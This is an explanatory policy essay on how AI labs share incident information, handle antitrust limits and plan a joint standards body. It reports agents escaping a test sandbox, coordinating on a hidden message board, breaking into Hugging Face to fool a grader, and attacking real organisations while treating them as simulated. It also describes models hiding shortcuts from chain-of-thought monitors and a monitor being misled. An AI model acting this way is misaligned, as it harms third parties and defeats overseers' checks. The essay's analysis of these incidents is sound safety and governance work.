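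The partners could learn much more by testing each other's unreleased models, perhaps two weeks before release. This would be riskier, since a leak could spoil a launch, so each lab might prefer to have its rival run the tests on the lab's own computers. But if the rival raised a serious warning, the lab would have to choose between fixing the model and keeping its release date, and the rival would see which it chose.

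## Sharing threat information and responding to incidents together

Laboratories use joint tests to find problems before they cause harm, but they may also need to work together when somebody attacks their models or the models themselves do damage. By 2026 six companies had a private channel for warning each other about such incidents. The information they are known to have shared mostly concerns outsiders who try to misuse, break into or copy their models. When the companies' own agents attacked other organisations that year, rivals appear to have found out from public announcements.

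### How a joint response would work

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that large AI companies fund to work on safety. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of warnings and lessons, and it depends heavily on trust. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a public authority after a defined event. Incident response is the urgent work of stopping an incident and repairing the damage, and the affected company normally leads it.

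In a joint response, rival laboratories would exchange warnings and work together on repairs. No laboratories are known to have done this from start to finish, but security teams handle attacks on ordinary software in much the same way. Suppose a laboratory's agents escape from a test through a flaw in software that its competitors also use.

The laboratory first has to detect the escape. Doing this alone reveals nothing to rivals, but companies would catch more escapes if they shared warning signs such as suspicious accounts and network addresses. Sharing these signs shows rivals what the laboratory's monitoring can detect, and therefore what it probably misses.

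After an incident, a laboratory should notify its rivals within hours, before anyone knows exactly what happened. In doing so, it reveals that it has made a serious mistake, and perhaps that it has an unreleased model capable of exploiting one. A competitor could leak this to customers or journalists, and the warning may also turn out to be wrong.

Containing an incident means fixing the flaw and, if necessary, stopping tests or training. Rivals can then guess how long the laboratory's next model will be delayed. They take a risk too, because they may have to interrupt their own work based on claims from a competitor that would benefit from the delay.

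Joint analysis is probably the hardest step to agree on. To find out why the agents escaped, engineers need records of what the agents did and how they reasoned, and those records can reveal training methods and the abilities of future products.

Publication then lets the whole industry learn from the failure. It also gives regulators, customers and anyone with grounds to sue a signed account of what went wrong.

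Whether a laboratory gains from joining depends on how honest it expects the others to be. Suppose six laboratories each have a 20% chance of a serious incident in a given year. Warning the others costs the sender 3 units of embarrassment and legal risk, and is worth 1 unit to each recipient. A member that always reports expects to pay 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 units a year. If the other five report a fraction *q* of their incidents, it expects to receive

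5 × 0.2 × *q* = *q* units.

A lab therefore benefits from joining only if the other members report at least 60% of their incidents. Legal protection that reduced a lab's loss from sending a warning from 3 units to 1 would lower that figure to 20%. But a dishonest member gains the most by receiving warnings and sending none, and its partners can't easily tell when it has withheld one.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

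The Forum dates from July 2023. In March 2025, all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced AI. The members in 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not SpaceXAI.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that members may share. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The second is threats, meaning people or methods that aim to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act without human direction.

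The agreement also lets recipients use the information only for safety and security, such as improving their defences, designing safety tests or fixing known gaps in a model's safety training. This rule addresses the danger that a rival will join in order to learn from its competitors. It is hard to police, though, because an engineer can't forget what a competitor's model is able to do. A comment in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full text is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the members enforce the rule.

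The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May, the Forum added that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

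These are an industry body's claims about its own success. The body does not say how many warnings were shared or which companies sent them, so one member could be supplying nearly all of them. If the channel builds trust, it probably does so because members can see who contributes, how quickly and how candidly, which outsiders have no way to check.

The best-known exchange was about copying models by distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using the Forum to help detect Chinese competitors who copied their models in breach of their terms of service. There is a safety argument for stopping them. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a US House committee that copying transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

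But the three companies also had an obvious commercial reason to cooperate. Even a laboratory that cared nothing for safety would want to stop others from copying its product, so the exchange is weak evidence of anyone's integrity. It does show that the channel works when the sender loses little by giving a warning and the victims have a common opponent. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what competitors may share under antitrust and export law, and singled out distillation as a subject where it would help.

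### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but meant to keep each agent isolated. The agents exploited flaws in the test environment's software to reach the internet, then used exposed passwords and further flaws to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

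Information about this moved slowly at first and then very fast.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | That team |
| 27 June | Security staff trace an alert to the agents and advise that the test need not stop | On-call staff |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports a flaw that the agents had exploited | JFrog, the software's maker |
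| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by AI agents of unknown origin | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public, including rivals |

On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found passwords that the agents had collected and got in touch again. Hugging Face recognised two of the passwords and had found the name of an OpenAI computer in its own investigation, which meant the two companies had been investigating the same attack separately.

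OpenAI's technical report describes contact with Hugging Face, JFrog and the owners of other affected services during the initial response. It mentions no private warning to rival laboratories or the Forum, although there may have been one. A private warning would have given rivals only about an extra day, because the public announcement came so soon after the discovery.

A warning in late May could have gained them almost eight weeks. The Forum recommends voluntary channels like its own for early signs that fall short of a reportable incident, and agents leaving each other notes in a place they were not supposed to use seem to qualify. But the security leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July did not grasp the significance of the agents' message board, which another team had seen, so they were in no position to warn competitors about it.

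OpenAI invited METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control potentially untrustworthy AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task or unethical but joined anyway.

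OpenAI's first announcement described models trying to take test solutions from Hugging Face's database, but METR concluded that the models were mainly trying to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters to other laboratories because hiding the answers better would stop a model that is trying to steal them, but not one that is looking for a way to deceive the grader.

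When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked their requests because they contained real attack code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff instead used GLM-5.2, a freely available model, on their own computers. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security professionals. Laboratories could agree beforehand to give any victim of such an attack the same access within an hour.

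### What the investigators could see

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. By the end, they had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, had spoken in some depth with nine researchers, and had used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing for the analysis. METR took no payment.

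OpenAI still decided what the investigation covered. It limited the period to 26 June to 13 July and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. These limits excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and how it had handled the warnings. The investigators could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

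OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the report. METR stood by its findings, but acknowledged that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had influenced some decisions about wording and redactions.

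The investigators also had too much material to read in full, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found mistakes in the model's work and could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the company's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. METR's findings describe what the agents did, but they do not answer these questions or show whether OpenAI's managers responded responsibly, which is what a rival would most want to know before deciding how far to trust the company.

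### What other laboratories did

Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies had pressed OpenAI for details, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The report appeared on 26 August, the same day as METR's.

Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that ran the tests had left the connection open. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. Neither of the two it had reached by then had noticed anything.

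The post commended OpenAI for its disclosure and encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews. It also listed ways in which Anthropic's incidents compared favourably with OpenAI's. One was that they seemed closer to operational mistakes than to failures of alignment (giving a model acceptable aims and behaviour). According to the post, Claude had attacked real companies because it believed they were part of a simulation.

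Anthropic later withdrew much of that defence. While gathering records for METR in August, its staff found a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. They then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In a fuller assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. Its researchers reran the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software, and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also reported that another model had deleted its target's records, which it had left out of the July post.

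A company that corrects a flattering account of itself gives rivals better evidence of integrity than one that lets it stand. Anthropic's correction would be stronger evidence if no outsider had been about to investigate. Anthropic had agreed to give METR access to these incidents for at least eight weeks, including records from outside the period in which they occurred, and to let employees share confidential information, so it had a good reason to correct itself before METR did. But Anthropic had chosen to accept that scrutiny, on wider terms than OpenAI had offered in July.

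OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond jointly. OpenAI published its disclosure, Anthropic read it and checked its own systems, and each then dealt separately with METR. This still worked fairly well. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might not have found its own incidents for months. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) likewise describes developers quickly finding similar cases that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

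The labs may also have cooperated privately. In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed safety work with its two main rivals. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the work had by then been going on for several weeks, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*. It would therefore have started in the weeks after the break-in, but this does not prove that the break-in was the cause.

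### Whether candour paid

OpenAI got little immediate credit for its announcement. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called it a PR exercise first and an admission second. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million of computing to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. The chipmaker Nvidia set up an alliance for sharing defensive AI tools and left OpenAI out, according to Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*.

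On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reported that some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such tests outside EU law.

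OpenAI could probably not have kept its role secret for long, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, reported it to the police and found the name of an OpenAI computer in the evidence. A company that causes serious harm also should not escape a lawsuit by admitting it. California is therefore not simply punishing OpenAI for its honesty. Still, OpenAI's technical report gives any plaintiff a dated list of the warnings the company missed, and a lawyer at another laboratory could reasonably conclude that the next report should include less detail.

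Anthropic's position is a better test of whether candour is rewarded. Two of its victims had noticed nothing, so Anthropic could have stayed silent with a fair chance of not being found out. If the Commission treats it the same as a company whose victim had already called the police, laboratories will learn that it is risky to search their own records. An investigation is not a penalty, however, and the Commission could still give credit for voluntary disclosure. Investors do not seem to have been very alarmed, given the size of Anthropic's share sale in November.

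Penalties for concealed incidents would have to be much higher than for reported ones to make disclosure the cheaper choice. Suppose outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering a hidden incident, and disclosing it would cost the company $50 million in fines and legal fees. Hiding it is cheaper on average unless discovery would cost more than $500 million. A regulator can change this by lowering penalties for incidents that companies report, raising them for incidents they conceal, or making concealment harder. It also has to deal with companies that avoid looking for incidents, because a law that punishes them only for incidents they know about makes it safest to keep few records and not search them.

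A laboratory risks less by publishing a mistake that has hurt nobody. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google described a training run in which it had meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but had accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often. This apparent improvement came partly from the model learning not to mention them, as the share of its shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

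Any laboratory that reads its models' reasoning to catch bad behaviour can use this result, and repeating the mistake would be an expensive way to learn it. The result supports the warning that researchers from several laboratories gave a year earlier in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Tests in Anthropic's assessment also showed that one of the company's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

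Google risked much less than Anthropic or OpenAI, so its account is weaker evidence of good faith. But laboratories make many more harmless mistakes than disastrous ones, and they could routinely publish the harmless ones. A company that did so for several years would give rivals a long record to judge it by, rather than a single disclosure.

### Who receives a compulsory report

Several governments now require laboratories to report serious incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the laws of New York and California.

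| Arrangement | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | None published; sharing is voluntary | Other member companies |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The state government |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office |

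None of these laws requires a laboratory to warn its competitors. California's emergency office is due to publish yearly summaries from 2027, but they will leave out the companies' names, and by then most rivals will have replaced the models involved. A regulator can therefore know about an incident for months before the companies most likely to repeat it hear anything.

Shorter deadlines would have made little difference in July, since OpenAI announced its involvement the day after it linked its agents to the attack. It had taken weeks to recognise that the earlier signs mattered, and a deadline that starts when an incident is discovered cannot speed that up.

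The definition of an incident can matter more than the reporting deadline. California's definition mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that state officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. So OpenAI may have had no duty to report the break-in to California, even though the state later sued the company over it. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

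The Forum argues for narrow definitions, because too many trivial reports would make the serious ones hard to spot. It also warns that companies will share less with each other if sharing can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. Both points are reasonable, though they come from an organisation whose members would have to comply with the rules. A law could address both by requiring reports only for serious harm and protecting anyone who voluntarily shares an early warning.

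Unlike the Forum's agreement, compulsory reporting covers companies that would never volunteer. But a report required by law is weaker evidence of a company's goodwill than a voluntary one. Neither arrangement covers everyone who matters. Matias and Zhang point to University of Toronto researchers who showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The people who run such models may belong to no forum and fall outside laws written for large developers.

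### What aviation does to make people report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

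The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 by inviting pilots and controllers to report near misses. Many hesitated to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has technical expertise but no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received well over a million reports.

NASA removes names and other identifying details before it passes on the lessons. The FAA promises not to use the reports to punish anyone. If it learns of an unintentional violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it normally imposes no fine or suspension on a pilot who reported the event within ten days. The promise does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. This protection gives pilots a reason to report promptly.

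Under these rules, the Hugging Face break-in would count as an accident, and a report would not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit. The message board a team noticed in May would have been a near miss. With a similar system for AI, someone on that team could have reported it without waiting for managers to decide it mattered, and engineers elsewhere could have checked whether their own agents were leaving each other notes.

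Anonymity would be much harder to preserve than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft every day, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and their engineers know a lot about one another's systems. The collecting body could hold reports back until it had several of the same kind, or describe only the weakness and the remedy, but either precaution would make the warning slower or less useful. An engineer's report might also contain trade secrets, something pilots' reports rarely contain.

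At a meeting of national leaders in October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international trial of AI incident reporting so that lessons would spread beyond a single country or company (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). The trial's designers would have to decide whether the body that receives the reports may also punish the companies that send them, and the FAA's experience in 1975 suggests that it should not.

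A system like NASA's would do more for safety than for trust between laboratories. If it hides the source of every report, no laboratory can tell which of its rivals have been candid. Companies could improve safety and build some trust by reporting a near miss anonymously at once, then identifying themselves a few months later, after fixing the fault. Laboratories would then begin to think that a rival that never claimed a report had either been very lucky or not been fully honest.

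## Antitrust law and the plan for a joint standards body

Antitrust law limits what AI laboratories can agree to, however much they trust each other. It forbids competitors from restraining trade together, so an agreement to slow AI development could be illegal even if every company signed it for the sake of safety. Joint testing and incident warnings are much less risky, but legal uncertainty may discourage those too. In September 2026 the laboratories' leaders disagreed about whether they needed the government's permission to cooperate. Subscribers sued four of the companies less than a week after the companies' leaders endorsed a slowdown. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile planning a joint standards body.

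### What competitors may agree on

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts apply it in two ways. They usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal *per se*, meaning they do not consider whether the agreement did any good. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

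Sharing test methods carries less antitrust risk. Suppose OpenAI gives Anthropic 500 questions that test whether a model will help someone build a biological weapon, with instructions for grading the answers. Customers can still choose between the same products at the same prices, and both products may improve. Felstead thinks most such work, including red-teaming between laboratories and sharing incident reports, would probably survive a legal challenge. The exchange becomes riskier if the engineers also mention when their next model will go on sale or what it will cost, because companies that know each other's plans can compete less hard without agreeing to.

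Agreeing to delay a release risks breaking antitrust law. If the two laboratories promised each other not to sell a new model before March, their customers would have less choice until then, and a court could treat the promise as a limit on output. If they agreed on a minimum price for their safest models, their intention to pay for safety research would not protect them.

The antitrust risk of a joint pause depends on how the pause comes about. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, the others should stop similar work until the danger is under control. They described four versions, which Felstead assesses as follows.

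| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each laboratory decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| The laboratories sign a contract to pause if any of their models fails | Considerable, and possibly illegal *per se* |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them when one has failed | Still risky, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
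| A law requires the pause | None |

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that companies cannot defend an agreement by claiming that competition is bad for the public, and that only Congress can make such an exception to antitrust law. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. An AI laboratory would be making a similar argument if it told a court that competition itself makes AI dangerous.

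The law therefore makes trust between laboratories more useful but harder to build. A laboratory may slow down on its own and hope its rivals follow, as in the stag hunt, but asking them for a promise is legally risky. Keeping a costly promise would have been some of the best evidence of good faith. Even a public offer can create legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had explained on a call with analysts how the company would end a price war if its only rival went along. An AI company that offers to extend a 30-day delay if a competitor does the same would be safer making the offer to a regulator.

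Enforcement also gives partners reasons to distrust each other. The first company to confess to a criminal cartel can escape prosecution, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. In civil cases, plaintiffs can claim three times their losses and collect the whole sum from any one of the companies. If a court found that an illegal slowdown had cost 30 million subscribers $10 each, the $300 million loss would become $900 million in damages. One laboratory could have to pay all of it because of an email written by a rival's executive.

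### Proposals to make safety work lawful

Felstead's proposals would mostly protect joint research and warnings, and only one deals directly with pauses. That proposal would amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which already requires courts to judge joint research by the rule of reason. Partners who notify the government can also limit any damages to the actual loss, which would be $300 million instead of $900 million in the example. The act probably covers laboratories that design safety tests together under a contract. But it does not cover agreements that restrict the sale of a product, so Felstead would add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review.

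Another proposal copies the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier models, the most capable ones. The exemption would be especially useful for urgent warnings, because a security team that has just found escaped AI agents cannot wait for a lawyer to weigh the effects on competition.

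The government could also act without Congress. Until December 2024, the Department of Justice and the FTC had guidelines that presumed some joint projects lawful, for example if the partners together held no more than 20% of the market. Felstead wants new guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research, because the leading laboratories are too large to qualify under the old limits. A laboratory can also describe a planned project to the Department of Justice and ask how the department would respond. Two companies that wanted to test each other's unreleased models could use this procedure now.

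A serious weakness of official guidance is that it does not stop private plaintiffs from suing and that the next administration can change it. Felstead pointed this out ten months before the issue became topical.

### The disagreement over a waiver

When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, he asked the government to mediate between the laboratories, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Three days later, according to Claims Journal, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that the company did not think it needed a waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google, and pointed out that airlines also help each other with safety.

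They may both have been right, because they were talking about different kinds of cooperation. Airlines share reports of near misses, and laboratories can probably do the same under existing law. What Amodei had in mind was closer to airlines agreeing among themselves to fly less until flying is safer, which they do not do.

Congress was divided as well. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to extract data. By mid-September the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill, according to Claims Journal's source. The exemption would cover sharing warnings but not agreeing to a delay. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption, because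 they could use it to stifle competition.

On 18 September, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs want to represent paying users nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed, largely through the public statements of 12 September, to slow down, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the plaintiffs live in Florida and California.

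The plaintiffs may find it hardest to prove that there was an agreement at all. The leaders endorsed a direction without promising to hold back any particular model. Companies can lawfully act alike if each has independently reached the same conclusion, and courts have refused to infer a conspiracy from similar conduct alone. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if private messages showed that the executives had coordinated their statements or exchanged release plans. Even if the suit fails, it could discourage cooperation, because executives now know that brief praise for a rival's proposal may appear in a complaint.

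The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said the danger was in leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. Many people who want slower development would agree, although the plaintiffs say in their complaint that it harms consumers. No ruling on these claims was publicly known by early December.

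A waiver could help laboratories judge each other even if few of them used it, because without one, legal risk is a respectable excuse for refusing to cooperate. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is trustworthy. A trustworthy rival with no waiver would decline a joint project half the time on its lawyers' advice, and an untrustworthy one would decline 80% of the time. A refusal would then lower the chance that the rival is trustworthy only to 38%. If a waiver meant that trustworthy rivals declined just 10% of the time, while untrustworthy ones still declined 80% of the time, a refusal would lower it to 11%. OpenAI has said that it needs no waiver, so it can less easily use this excuse.

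### The plan for a standards authority

The idea for the standards body came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed on 14 July 2026 that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he thought industry would have to provide most of the money, because the body would need large amounts of computing and staff whom the laboratories would also like to hire. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already discussing it before Amodei published his essay, so their cooperation predates the September enthusiasm.

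By late September the project had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They do not appear to have launched it by early December.

*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Push to Set Up AI Safety Organisation*, Li's Chinese summary of that report, lists the planned tasks. SAFA would support outside testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out what the laboratories' earlier voluntary promises require in practice. That last task may build the most trust, because rivals and auditors could then check promises that are now too vague.

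The working group has also not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or leave testing to CAISI, the government's testing centre, which some members think lacks the resources. Stan notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) that SAFA's enforcement powers are unclear too.

The standards body's leadership is also undecided. JRJ's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Reportedly Push to Form AI Safety Standards Body* (2026, in Chinese) says that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, who was a White House adviser on AI until June, about becoming chief executive. Li names several other people under consideration, some of whom nobody had yet contacted. One possible scientific adviser was Beth Barnes, who runs METR. Barnes knows the field extremely well, but METR might want SAFA to certify it as an auditor, so she would have to stay out of that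 decision.

SAFA would be weaker than the comparison with FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, suggests. FINRA is a private organisation that American brokers fund, but a broker generally has to belong to it to deal with the public. It can fine its members, suspend them or bar them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and hears appeals. SAFA would have no agency above it, and nothing in the reported plan would stop a laboratory from leaving after a bad result.

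### How voluntary the cooperation is

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had originally hoped for a body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order to create a regulator run jointly with industry. According to Stan, the draft did not get enough support inside the administration. Li adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

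This makes the cooperation weaker evidence of goodwill. A laboratory that cared little about safety might still take part to please the White House or to keep its rivals from writing the rules without it. Still, the government apparently left the content of the standards to the companies. A laboratory that argued for a strict rule that its own next model would struggle to meet would give its rivals some evidence that it cared about safety.

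The request also put pressure on the companies without giving them legal protection. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to keep prices high, and later argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and tolerated it. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) that this was no defence, because Congress had not authorised the scheme. If the laboratories agreed to a delay as part of their standards, they could not use the White House's encouragement as a defence.

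The accord that Trump signed with six companies on 29 September mixes pressure and choice in a similar way. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", and that the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what it asked. Each company polices itself, with an auditor that it hires, and nothing in the accord's reported terms lets one laboratory inspect another. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) nevertheless quotes Trump as saying, "They're going to be policing each other."

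In December the government's AI task force and the six signatories agreed on deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. These include controls that keep models from unexpectedly getting into computer systems. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

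The companies will therefore probably choose their auditors before SAFA has said what makes an auditor competent or independent. If they choose very different auditors, the reports will be hard to compare. SAFA could still fix this by certifying auditors later, but it would then have to reject a firm that one of its founders had already hired.

A body without government oversight may have one advantage in 2026. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the government's testing centre were reporting informally to an office of the White House, which raised doubts about the centre's independence. A laboratory on bad terms with the administration might prefer to send an unreleased model to SAFA, but it would have to believe that SAFA was independent of the two rivals that helped found it.

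### What gave the nuclear operators' institute its force

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, takes its title from the operators' belief that another serious accident at the worst-run plant could shut down all the others. Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

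INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks, roughly every two years. Some of the inspectors are on loan from other operators, so they bring home ideas as well as giving advice. INPO then grades the plant. It does not publish the grades, but its president has announced them to the chief executives at a private annual meeting, where a low grade is embarrassing. The grade also affects how much the company pays the industry's mutual insurer.

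INPO could also rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had much harsher powers. For years INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, without much success. In March 1987 the commission closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. According to Rees, INPO then told the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that its recovery plan was inadequate, and let other companies' chief executives know. Philadelphia Electric's chairman and president soon left.

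Peer pressure had failed at Peach Bottom until the regulator closed the plant. The threat of regulation probably made the other executives more eager to press a laggard, because stricter rules would hurt them all. American plants became much more reliable after 1979. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because the regulator was also demanding more.

INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten nearly all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor government inspectors had caught the damage in time.

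Each AI laboratory's fortunes also depend on how the others behave, though less than in nuclear power. The alarm after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face led to closer scrutiny of Anthropic as well. However, a customer who leaves OpenAI because of a scandal may well go to Anthropic. When INPO began, most electricity companies were regional monopolies, so an inspector from one could not use what he saw to take another's customers. Lending engineers to SAFA to inspect a competing laboratory would raise all the worries about secrets that hamper direct exchanges.

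### Why Responsible Care did less

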